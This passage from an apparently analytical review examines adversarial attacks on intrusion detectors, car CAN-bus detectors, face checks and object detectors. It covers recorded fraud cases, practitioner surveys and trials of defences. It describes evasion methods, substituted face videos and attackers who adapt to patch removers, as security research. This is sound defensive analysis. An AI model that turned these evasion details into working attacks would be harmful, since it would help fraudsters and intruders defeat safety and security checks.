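These percentages only roughly measure how much of the traffic is impossible. The timing attack recalculates its features from actual packets, so its windows should always pass the arithmetic check. Some failed, which suggests that the check also rejects possible traffic, perhaps in windows with very few packets. On DataSense, the timing attack's windows failed about as often as those of the feature-space attacks for several types of traffic. Still, the gap on the backdoor traffic suggests that a good part of the feature-space attacks' success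 came from windows that no intruder could produce.

Feature-space experiments tend to overstate the danger because they include changes that cannot occur in traffic, assume access that intruders rarely have, and do not test whether the attack still works. They are still useful for comparing classifiers and finding weak ones, since a classifier that resists every small change to its features should also resist the small changes that can occur in traffic.

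A feature-space test that allows only small changes can miss attacks that make larger ones. Researchers limit changes to an image so that people won't notice them, but nobody looks at most network traffic, so an intruder can double the number of packets in a flow if the attack still works.

### Forged messages inside a car

*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio et al., 2025) examines whether altered messages on a car's CAN bus still do what the attacker wants. The CAN bus is the internal network over which the car's control units exchange values such as engine speed. The CAN protocol does not authenticate senders, so anyone who controls one unit can send messages in the name of another. Intrusion detectors on the bus flag values that do not fit the preceding ones.

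The experiments covered six detectors. Four predict the next message and measure how far it differs from the real one. The other two are autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct the data and measure the error. The experiments used two datasets. ReCAN contains more than two hours of real driving data, with synthetic attacks added for the experiments. Car Hacking contains attacks that earlier researchers carried out on a real car, with limits to keep the car safe.

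On ReCAN, the alterations lowered detection by up to 60 percentage points when the attacker knew the detector, up to 39 when they had only its training data, and up to 43 when they had neither. The last figure is higher than the second, apparently because the last group includes attacks computed on a model with the same design as the target, trained on a different part of the same recording. The 43-point fall comes from such a pair of models, both of the simplest type.

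Attacks were much more effective when the attacker knew the exact model. In one attack, the intruder gradually moves a value to a false target over 25 messages. One of the predictors originally detected 63% of these messages. An attacker with full knowledge of that predictor reduced the detection rate to 12%. With a model of the same design trained on separate data, the same method reduced it only to 48%.

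Longari and colleagues found that alterations which evaded the detector often defeated the purpose of this attack. The algorithm moved the false value back towards normal until the message closely resembled ordinary traffic. If an attacker wants to report a speed of zero while the car is doing 50 km/h, but the altered messages report 49, the attack achieves almost nothing. It is still counted as a success if the success rate measures only evasion.

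The results on Car Hacking are more worrying. One method lowered the detection rate for false engine-speed messages from 100% to about 15% for five of the six detectors, even when the attacker had access to neither the detectors nor their training data. The average change to the messages rounds to zero, so the false values probably kept their effect. The sixth detector, a more complex autoencoder, still detected every false message.

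Some attacks on ReCAN needed no alteration to evade detection. When the intruder silenced a control unit and replayed its earlier messages at the normal rate, the best detector found 36% of them and the simplest found almost none. Such an attacker would have little use for an adversarial algorithm. They would already control a unit on the bus, and gaining that control is much harder than putting a sticker on a road sign.

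### Old and simulated traffic

Many experiments use datasets that bear little resemblance to current network traffic. Zhang and colleagues consider KDD-Cup99 and its revised version, NSL-KDD, no longer representative because they lack modern types of traffic and attack. In their 2025 study, Ennaji and colleagues list 17 earlier papers on attacks against network detectors. Six used KDD-Cup99, NSL-KDD or both, and seven used CIC-IDS2017, which is about nine years old. Ennaji and colleagues judge that 11 of the 17 failed to preserve the relationships between features.

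Newer data can have other problems. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is simulated, so a classifier may learn features of the simulation instead of the attacks. Raj and colleagues' classifiers received each flow's timestamp and identifier. If the attacks in a recording took place at particular times, a classifier can recognise them by their timestamps, which would help explain an accuracy of 99.98%. The paper also reports 225,234 flows of one type of flood in a table but 154,981 in the text.

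Attacks are also far more common in these datasets than on most networks, making up 38% of the flows in Zhang and colleagues' test set. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless flows, on a network where one flow in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million flows, it would correctly flag 99 attacks and wrongly flag 9,999 harmless flows, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. The operator would probably raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, and the detector would then miss more attacks, even if the attacker had not altered them. Experiments that report accuracy falling from 99% therefore start from a level of performance that a deployed detector may never reach.

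### Other controls, and the comparison with object detectors

An intruder who evades the classifier still faces other defences. A firewall may refuse the connection, and the intruder needs a valid password or an unpatched fault to enter the target computer. Security software on that computer may detect a new program or altered files. Many networks also use signature rules, which search for known attack patterns. The Phantom State Attack leaves the contents of packets unchanged, so a rule that matches those contents should still work unless encryption hides them. However, an intruder with a stolen password may produce ordinary-looking traffic without special effort.

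Evading an intrusion detector is more useful to an attacker when other controls are weak. Industrial equipment and in-vehicle networks often cannot authenticate commands, so the detector may be the only control that would reveal a forged one. Even there, an alarm does not necessarily stop the command. Evasion also fails to help the attacker if the altered message no longer has its intended effect.

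These experiments add some support to the analogy with object detectors. Some of the methods are the same, since Longari and colleagues adapted theirs from attacks on image models. Researchers in both fields also found it much easier to alter stored data than to produce the same effect through a camera or a network.

These success rates still do not apply to object detectors, and the timing attack depends on windows that an object detector does not have. A printed pattern has to work despite distance, folds and changing light, while a packet normally arrives exactly as the sender wrote it. An intruder may therefore control a traffic classifier's input more precisely than a camera's, but has less freedom to change it without breaking the attack. A paper on object detectors that cites intrusion detection as a reason for concern still needs evidence from cameras, such as the trials of printed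 clothing.

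## Recorded attacks and surveys of practitioners

Researchers carried out the experimental attacks described so far. Criminals have also defeated face checks, and protesters have stopped driverless cars, but the best-documented cases involved simpler methods than adversarial examples.

### Fake tax invoices in Shanghai

The best-known case is a fraud against a government-run identity check in China. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that a criminal group bought personal information and high-definition photographs on the black market. The group used an app to turn the photographs into videos of faces nodding, blinking and opening their mouths, then fed the videos to the identity check in place of the phone camera's picture. This let a shell company issue fake tax invoices to clients. Prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou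 district charged two people, Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018.

In this fraud, the system received a clear picture of the right person's face making plausible movements, so the detector, the liveness check and the recogniser could all work as designed and still admit an impostor. The weakness was the assumption that the picture came from the camera. The fraud needed no adversarial example, and training the models to resist adversarial patterns would not have removed that weakness.

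*虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (袁, 2021), a Shanghai newspaper report on a briefing by the same prosecutors, adds that the people who made the videos had also helped others get past checks in government, security, payment and shopping apps. This suggests that they ran a service, whose customers would have needed money but no technical skill. The video makers faced criminal liability for infringing citizens' personal information.

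Later records describe the case less accurately. The invoices had a face value of 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million), and the South China Morning Post reports that the group made millions of yuan. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, states that the two people "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million", which confuses the face value of the invoices with what the group made. AVID also files the case under "Adversarial Example", so a count of entries by label would wrongly include it as an adversarial attack on a government face check, when the group only substituted a video.

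### Face videos in bulk, and a helpful roommate

The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026) reports that police in Qingdao broke up a network that had used AI to make more than 50,000 moving face videos. Fraudsters used them to get past face checks, register false accounts and run scams. The figure counts videos, not successful checks, and the details need some caution because the OECD's summary is machine-written. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* reports prison sentences and fines in an earlier case in Guangzhou, where the offenders sold personal information that customers used to make fake face videos.

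Some thieves trick the real account holder into passing the face check, so they need no fake image. Soha's *Đi thuê nhà bị bạn trọ lấy trộm 46,5 triệu đồng*, a Vietnamese report based on the Chinese outlet The Paper, describes a factory worker in Jiangmen whose roommate pointed a phone at him, praised his haircut and asked him to nod and shake his head. These movements completed a face check on the worker's own account. The roommate then moved 12,000 yuan to himself in eight transfers, and repaid it after the police contacted him. Even a perfect liveness detector and face recogniser would have accepted the worker, because the camera recorded the right person, alive and moving.

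Caixin Global (2022) reports that a Beijing woman lost 430,000 yuan in June 2021. A caller posing as a police officer persuaded her to move her savings into a new account, and scammers emptied it within minutes through transfers that should have required face verification. Her loss would be the same whether they used a photograph, a synthetic video or a computed pattern, so investigators can identify the method only if they recover the image or the equipment.

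### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco. The cars stopped and did not move until someone removed the cone. The group opposed the expansion of robotaxi services and encouraged others to copy the method. California's regulator approved the expansion in August.

A cone is a real object, and the activists did not need to know how the cars recognised it. The cone may have looked like an obstacle or blocked a sensor, and the activists relied on the cars stopping as a precaution in either case.

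The protesters also have a clear motive, which attackers in most driving experiments lack. They want to obstruct robotaxis, so they gain when a car fails by stopping, but a car that ran a stop sign and injured someone would damage their cause. They might therefore use an appearing attack, which makes the car brake for an object that isn't there, but would have little use for a hiding attack. Even an appearing attack would add little, because a traffic cone already stops the car.

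### Exercises and incidents

The tax fraud also appears in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue includes exercises as well as crimes, so its length is weak evidence of how often criminals attack AI systems.

Three of its cases concern face checks. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, a copy of one record, describes a physical attack on a commercial face identification service that combined ordinary hacking with adversarial methods. MITRE's own red team, which attacks systems to test them, carried it out. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that a red team at the biometrics company iProov fed face-swapped video into remote identity checks in a test environment. The third case, the tax fraud, did not use an adversarial pattern, and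 it is the only one of the three that PromptRiskDB and SecurityBrief describe as a crime rather than a test.

An early version of the catalogue, copied in Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, lists 11 cases and claims that attacks "are being seen in-the-wild". None of the titles mentions a car or a security camera. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS, and argues that many carry limited risk. In some, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

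News reports can also make tests look like real attacks. Fortune (2019) reports that masks fooled WeChat and AliPay payment tablets and that a photograph on a phone fooled a self-boarding terminal at Schiphol airport. A team from the company Kneron ran these tests, which showed that the systems were weak, but nobody stole money or boarded a plane under a false name.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, another public collection, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. Their search is more than three years old. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues instead of reporting a new search.

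### What practitioners report

Databases mostly collect cases that someone has made public. Anonymous surveys can also reach attacks that companies kept to themselves.

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, including ten in cybersecurity, five in healthcare and four in government. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on such systems, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst called the subject "futuristic" and was more worried about targeted phishing emails and malware.

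The researchers also asked which attack would harm each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Two chose adversarial examples, and none chose physical-world adversarial examples. The published counts add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack.

The zero for physical attacks is weak evidence about driving or security cameras. Kumar and colleagues suggest that physical attacks ranked low because the organisations had no physical products such as cars or drones. They also asked about harm rather than experience, so an organisation could name an attack it had never suffered or omit one it had.

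Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked about experience directly. Of 139 practitioners, 24 (17.3%) had seen someone circumvent an AI system or workflow. Their descriptions fall into four groups:

| Description of the circumvention | Replies |
|---|---|
| Attack on machine learning itself | 5 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security problem, such as hijacked computing power | 4 |
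| Empty or too vague to classify | 9 |

Of the five attacks on machine learning, two were poisoning and three were evasion, the researchers' term for inputs that make a trained model err. In one evasion case, users gamed a job-search system. In the other two, errors in an autonomous vehicle's image recognition led to dangerous path planning, but the practitioners doubted that anyone had caused these errors on purpose.

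The survey thus contains no confirmed adversarial attack on an object detector, but the two vehicle reports show why such an attack might be hard to recognise. When a detector misses an object, an engineer can usually think of several innocent explanations, such as glare or an unusual angle, and may never look for a deliberate cause. The nine unclassifiable replies could also include attacks of any kind.

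A later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), examined how many systems an outsider could attack. Of the 271 practitioners surveyed, about 9% worked for carmakers or their suppliers and 14% in cybersecurity. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both submit inputs and obtain the model, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported that outsiders had the access needed for a black-box attack, which does not require the model.

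They also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that published black-box attacks need:

| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

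Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a range of query limits that is rare in practice. The mismatch is smaller than the table suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on systems that allow more, and about 24% of the systems allow at least 1,000. Grosse and colleagues' advice to design attacks with fewer than 100 queries would matter most for the 15.5% of systems in the table's second row.

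Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small number of exposed systems may help explain why researchers find so few incidents. This explanation fits online services better than cameras, because anyone who walks past a security camera supplies it with input. A practitioner who answered that outsiders cannot query the model may have considered only online access, and not a person wearing clothing with an adversarial pattern. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the answers cover only the channels practitioners know about, and that the real exposure may be higher.

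### The argument from cheaper means

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that achieves their aim. If they are right, a thief who can buy a face video will not pay someone to compute an adversarial pattern, and the risk from adversarial examples may be small.

Apruzzese and colleagues take their own evidence from phishing, in which a false web page tricks people into giving up passwords. A cybersecurity company gave them data from its deep-learning detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone. The vast majority of these phishing pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, they found evasive techniques known for decades. The website of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* includes screenshots of 100 such pages.

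In a 2021 competition, teams tried to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winner was the last, which suggests that using fewer queries took the winner more time. Researchers rarely count this kind of effort. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

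The paper's title claims only that real attackers don't compute gradients, though readers may take it to mean more. An attacker can also find an adversarial example by trial and error, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out for malware. A phishing page that someone alters until the detector accepts it is an adversarial example in the ordinary sense, even if its author knows nothing about gradients. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

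The cost argument also depends on how often an attacker can reuse the method. Suppose that designing an attack costs F, each attempt costs c, and a share p of attempts succeed. For an attacker who wants n successes, the average cost of each is

F/n + c/p

In an invented example, a face video might cost nothing to design and 20 yuan per attempt, and succeed 20% of the time, for an average of 100 yuan per success. A computed pattern might cost 50,000 yuan to design and 5 yuan per attempt, and succeed 25% of the time. One success with the pattern would cost 50,020 yuan, but the average would fall to 30 yuan over 5,000 successes. The pattern becomes cheaper than the video after 625 successes, if the operator does not update the model before then.

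A thief with one victim would therefore buy the video, but a network that makes 50,000 videos might have a reason to invest in something better. That incentive would grow if a new check cut the video's success rate from 20% to 1%. Each success with the video would then cost 2,000 yuan, and the pattern would pay for itself after 26 successes.

The fraudster might still turn to another simple method, as the roommate in Jiangmen did. Computed patterns are worth using only when they cost less than every remaining alternative, including bribery and deceiving the account holder. They also have to work reliably on a model that the attacker usually cannot inspect, which proved difficult in the experiments on printed patterns.

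Instead of using an adversarial attack, an intruder facing a security camera can look for a stretch of fence that no camera covers, wait for darkness or pose as a delivery driver. A saboteur can remove a stop sign, but this also endangers human drivers. A computed sticker might affect automated cars while human drivers still see a stop sign. The argument that attackers have easier methods is therefore weaker for an attacker who wants that effect, though nobody has recorded such an attacker.

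### What missing records can show

A lack of recorded attacks is strong evidence only if people would recognise and report an attack when it happened. If each attack independently has a probability r of reaching a public record, N attacks leave no record at all with probability

(1 − r)^N

If r is 50%, the chance that five attacks would all go unrecorded is about 3%. If r is 1%, the chance is 37% for a hundred attacks and 5% for 300. An empty database could therefore result from almost no attacks or from several hundred, depending on r, which nobody has measured.

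Attacks on road signs are probably the most likely to be recognized, because a sticker stays on the sign after the car has gone and crash investigators can photograph it. Victims usually discover identity fraud when they notice missing money, but police can prosecute the fraud without working out why each model accepted the face. An intruder who evades a security camera's detector triggers no alarm. After a theft, the owner may still have the video and notice the intruder's strange clothing, but could also assume that the detector made an ordinary mistake. Evasion of a network intrusion detector is the hardest to notice, because an alarm is the main thing that would lead someone to examine the traffic.

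Practitioners who know little about attacks are less likely to recognise them, whatever the application. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites an interview study by Boenisch and colleagues, who found that practitioners knew little about security threats because they gave priority to making their systems work. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about attacks they do recognise, since a public report may alarm customers and help other attackers. Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey was anonymous, but one person they approached still declined to take part because of confidentiality.

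These doubts mean that the records are much better evidence of which methods criminals use than of which they don't, but the doubts do not make undiscovered attacks probable. Substituted video is a proven threat to face authentication. The recorded cases give no rate of attack for printed patterns against security cameras and cars, but that does not mean the rate is zero.

### AI assistance and the skill of attackers

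AI has already reduced the skill needed for identity fraud. The Shanghai group needed purchased photographs, an app and a modified phone, while iProov's red team used face-swap tools that SecurityBrief describes as widely available. So far this has made the simple method easier, which gives attackers even less reason to use adversarial examples.

AI coding tools could also help people compute adversarial patterns, but code for this has long been free. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues mentioned three public toolkits for testing models against such attacks. It is harder to find out which model a product uses and to make the pattern work on it. An AI system that could extract the model from an app or a camera's software would help attackers much more than one that wrote the attack code, because it would turn a black-box attack into a white-box one.

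AI systems that can break into computer networks raise a related concern, since an intruder could use one to switch off a security camera's alarm. However, success on a simulated network is weak evidence that an AI system can evade intrusion detection unless the network has a working detector and defenders who respond to its alarms. Without them, a conspicuous attack succeeds as easily as a stealthy one, so the test shows only that the system can break in.

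## Trials of defences and the tests that rules require

Public records contain no confirmed adversarial attack on a car's detector or a security camera, so a defence is worth installing only if it has little effect on the detector's normal accuracy and speed. If it makes a detector miss more ordinary pedestrians, or report them a second late, it could do more harm than the attacks it prevents. A defence also has to work against attackers who know about it, which many published trials don't test.

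### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training set. The developer looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

average over images x of the largest L(x + δ, θ) among the allowed changes δ

where L is the detector's loss. In each round, a program changes a batch of images to raise the loss, as an attacker would, and then adjusts the model to lower the loss on those images.

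Most earlier work of this kind used faint changes to the whole image, which look nothing like a printed pattern. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, combined such changes with patches. Their program prepares each training image as follows:

1. It places a square patch at a random position on an object. If the position were always the same, the model could learn to find the object by looking for the patch.
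2. It divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where a change affects the loss most.
3. It adds a faint change, of at most 4/255, to the whole image.

About half the objects get no patch, so the model also learns from ordinary ones.

The table shows how well three detectors under attack found people, measured by AP50, the average precision when a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 50%. The attacks are Thys and colleagues' patch, the AdvTexture clothing pattern and AdvCaT, a later pattern that resembles camouflage.

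| Detector and training | Thys and colleagues' patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, earlier adversarial training | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| FCOS, ordinary | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS, earlier adversarial training | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
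| DN-DETR, ordinary | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| DN-DETR, earlier adversarial training | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

These are demanding tests, because the attacker had full access to each trained model. Under the patch attack, FCOS, a one-stage detector, scored 58.0% with PBCAT, only 4.1 points more than with no defence. Li and colleagues emphasise PBCAT's 28.1-point lead over earlier adversarial training, but that training had made FCOS much worse against this patch. The gain against AdvTexture, from zero to 55.1%, is much better evidence that the method works.

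Training Faster R-CNN only on square patches did not help against Thys and colleagues' patch. The model scored 35.4%, slightly below the undefended version. Adding the faint changes to the training raised the score to 72.8%, and selecting the squares by gradient raised it to 77.6%.

Adversarial training only slightly lowered Faster R-CNN's accuracy on photographs of pedestrians without an attack, from an AP50 of 96.2% to 95.4%. It changes only the model's parameters, so the finished detector runs as fast as before. Training took 38 to 48 hours on eight graphics cards, 29% to 50% longer than with the earlier method.

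PBCAT also needs a backbone already trained on attacked images. No such backbone was available for the YOLO family, so Li and colleagues left those detectors out. That is a considerable gap, since most trials of printed clothing targeted YOLO models and Apollo uses one to find traffic lights.

There is little physical evidence. The PBCAT detector found people wearing AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing in most frames of four videos. The clothes came from earlier studies, so they were not designed to attack this detector.

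### Finding and erasing the patch

A patch remover marks the pixels in an image that appear to belong to a patch, covers or smooths them, and then passes the image to an unchanged detector.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine patch removers on 11 detectors, using 94 patches and 94,000 images. The removers look for different signs of a patch. LGS looks for areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and Jedi for areas with unusually unpredictable pixel values. SAC uses a network trained to outline patches. NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that do not resemble ordinary images.

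Without a defence, the detectors' average AP50 for people was 30.7%. It rose to 76.5% with NutNet and 76.1% with PAD, which relies on a large general-purpose segmentation model. NutNet was among the fastest defences that remove adversarial patches, but PAD took about 30 seconds per image, long enough for a camera recording 25 frames a second to capture another 750.

A defence that removes patches can erase a person by mistake, hiding them from the detector even when there is no attack. PAD often mistook people for patches in tests with printed patches, where several removers that had done worse than PAD on stored images did better. Accuracy in locating patches also does not reliably predict protection. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet.

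Removers that learn from examples can fail on unfamiliar patterns. Against the AdvCloak pattern, AP50 with the remover SAC was only 4.2%. Zheng and colleagues then retrained SAC on their larger collection, which did not include AdvCloak, and AP50 rose to 71.3%. The same retraining raised AP50 with another remover, Ad-YOLO, only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

Tests that reuse the training patches do not show how well a defence handles unfamiliar ones. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect whether an image contains a patch. The best combination of image model and classifier was right about 99% of the time when the same patch appeared in training and testing. A different image model gave the best results on unfamiliar patches.

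### Attackers who know about the defence

In their main tests, Zheng and colleagues used patches computed for a detector without a remover. They describe these tests as a worst case because the attacker knew the detector's internals, but an attacker who also knew about the remover would include it in the calculation and look for a patch that gets past both. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

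Local gradients smoothing (LGS) can be easy to evade because it detects sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and designers of printed patterns already use a smoothness penalty that reduces those differences.

Li and colleagues tested several of the same removers against informed attackers. The table combines their results for Faster R-CNN with those of Zheng and colleagues. The two studies used different patches, images and trained versions of the detector, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

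| Remover | No attack (Li) | Uninformed attacker (Zheng) | Informed attacker (Li) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 46.4% | 37.3% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 85.8% | 47.0% |
| LGS | 95.9% | 80.6% | 24.1% |
| Ad-YOLO | 90.0% | 72.8% | 39.0% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| SAC | 96.2% | 65.8% | 57.1% |

NAPGuard and LGS did best against uninformed attackers, but the order of the removers almost reversed against informed ones. Jedi did best against informed attackers, although *PBCAT*'s text says SAC did, and LGS did worse than no defence. All the removers in the table scored below 4% against informed attackers who used AdvTexture clothing.

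An uninformed test measures accuracy under one patch, δ₀, which the attacker chose before the defence existed. Once the defence is installed, the attacker can choose a new patch, so the defence should be judged by the lowest accuracy over all the patches the attacker could make. That can't be higher than the accuracy under δ₀, and it may be far lower.

Even an informed test can miss the best attack. PAD remained fairly robust in Zheng and colleagues' own adaptive tests, and they attribute this to the model's complexity, which makes useful gradients hard to compute. This is weak protection if the attacker can find a patch without those gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine published defences for image classifiers and wholly or partly defeated seven, all of which relied on gradients being hard to use.

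Real attackers will often know less than the attackers in these trials, because vendors rarely reveal their models. A remover may therefore work better in practice than the last column suggests. But this advantage would depend on the attacker not knowing the model, and a single leak or extraction could end it.

### A guarantee from masked copies

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed on a given image, whatever the attacker knows. *DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first certified defence against patches that hide objects. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a more robust model that estimates where objects are. If the second model finds an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert.

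*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) reports that the guarantee covered only about 30% of objects in VOC and 10% in COCO, even for a patch that covered 1% of the image and lay far from the object. If a robotaxi stops at every alert, a saboteur can also use a hiding patch to stop it.

*ObjectSeeker* outputs a box instead of an alert. It draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it makes two copies of the image, blacking out one side of the line in the first copy and the other side in the second. It then runs an ordinary detector on every copy.

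Suppose an image is 600 pixels high and has a horizontal line every 20 pixels. A person occupies rows 200 to 500, counted from the top, and wears a patch in rows 260 to 310. In the copy with everything above the line at row 320 blacked out, the patch is gone but 60% of the person's height remains. The patch's pattern cannot affect any pixel in this copy, so if the detector finds the person there with one pattern, it will find the person with any other.

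The attacker could move the patch, so the certification program repeats this check for every allowed position. If a patch ends at row b, one of the copies begins no more than 20 rows below it and shows all of the person below row b + 20. A patch can defeat every copy only if it leaves too little of the person uncovered on all four sides. A garment that covers the whole body does this, so the guarantee does not protect against AdvTexture clothing.

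The copies produce many overlapping boxes for the same object, and removing the duplicates could give the attacker another opening. *ObjectSeeker* drops a box from a masked copy only if a box from the full image, with the same label, covers more than a share τ of it. If the dropped box m and the true object g have areas |m| and |g|, the box that replaces it must cover more than

(τ|m| − area of m outside g) / |g|

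of the object. With τ = 0.6 and a box around exactly the lower 60% of a person, the replacement has to cover more than 36% of them. The attacker can distort the result, but cannot make the person disappear from the list.

This guarantee is weaker than it may appear. A "person" box that fills the entire image also covers more than 36% of the person, so it meets the guarantee while giving little information about where the person is. Such a guarantee would be enough for an intrusion alarm, but a car has to determine whether the pedestrian is in its lane or on the pavement. The guarantee also doesn't cover false objects, and the certification in *ObjectSeeker* is mainly for a single patch.

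Xiang and colleagues report that *ObjectSeeker* certifies two to six times as many objects as *DetectorGuard* and loses about 1% in ordinary performance. However, it is slow. With 30 lines in each direction, the setting in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the detector has to process 120 masked copies as well as the original image. At 30 milliseconds each, one after another, that takes 3.6 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 60 metres. Processing the copies in parallel would be faster but would need much more hardware.

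In that comparison, *ObjectSeeker* scored 69.2% on YOLOv3 under a single patch, compared with 87.4% for NutNet and 32.2% with no defence. NutNet ranks higher because the attack was not adapted to either defence. *ObjectSeeker*'s guarantee would still hold, for the objects it covers, against an attacker who knew about the defence, while NutNet has no guarantee.

Masking has also worked on image classifiers. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) certified correct labels for 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image, leaving more than a third without a guarantee. Its accuracy on images without a patch was 83.9%.

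### Agreement between sensors

A second sensor can help if the attack affects only the first, but the designer has to decide what happens when the two disagree.

As an invented example, suppose a pattern makes the camera miss a pedestrian 80% of the time, while lidar misses the same pedestrian 5% of the time. If the errors are independent and the car brakes when either sensor reports a person, it misses the pedestrian 4% of the time. If it brakes only when both report one, it misses the pedestrian 81% of the time.

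The trade-off reverses for false objects. If a poster makes the camera detect a nonexistent object 80% of the time and lidar reports one there 1% of the time, a car that brakes when either sensor reports an object will brake in about 80% of cases. A car that brakes only when both do will brake in 0.8%. The choice also affects ordinary driving, because under the first rule the car brakes for false alarms from either sensor.

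An earlier experiment showed that one specially shaped object can deceive camera and lidar at once, so it is only an assumption that the two sensors fail independently. Lidar is little help with signs, but some production cars remember signs they have detected. This gives some protection against attacks that hide signs, although nobody seems to have designed it for that purpose.

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri reviewed 237 papers in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, of which 115 mainly concern defences. Only 33 of those deal specifically with autonomous systems, and the other 82 with computer vision in general. They warn that combining sensors can amplify an error instead of correcting it. They also note that Tesla's driver-assistance systems leave out lidar and radar, so those systems cannot cross-check different kinds of sensor.

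### Detecting altered traffic

Developers of network intrusion detection have borrowed adversarial training from image models. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used eight kinds of attack on a neural network to produce altered traffic records, then tested these records on 15 classifiers. The average share of attacks detected fell from 87% to 67% on test data that included the altered records.

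The proposed defence is a set of decision trees trained to sort records into normal traffic, ordinary attacks and altered attacks. An altered attack succeeds only if the trees label it normal, because both other labels raise an alarm.

| Defence | Average success rate of altered attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 56% (41% in the abstract) |
| Several ordinary classifiers voting | 55% to 60% |
| Adversarial training of single classifiers | 25% |
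| Adversarial training of a set of trees | 3% |

Voting gave no protection because the classifiers shared the same weaknesses. The 3% came from a test that favoured the defence. The classifier had trained on more than 820,000 altered records from the same eight attacks used in the test, and the attacker had computed those records without taking the defence into account. A second classifier identified with 97% accuracy which of the eight methods had altered a record, so each method leaves a recognisable trace, and a new method might leave a different one.

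Alatawi altered features rather than packets, and acknowledges that the test does not show whether traffic with those features could exist. If many of the altered records are arithmetically impossible, the classifier may have learned to detect impossible records, which a real intruder's packets would not produce.

The defended classifier had a balanced accuracy of 98%, which is the share of each class that it labelled correctly, averaged over the three classes. Because this figure is an average, it does not show how many harmless flows would trigger an alarm.

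### Official tests of liveness detection

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test liveness detection against attacks shown to the camera. It defines two error rates:

APCER = attacks of one type accepted as genuine / all attacks of that type

BPCER = genuine attempts rejected as attacks / all genuine attempts

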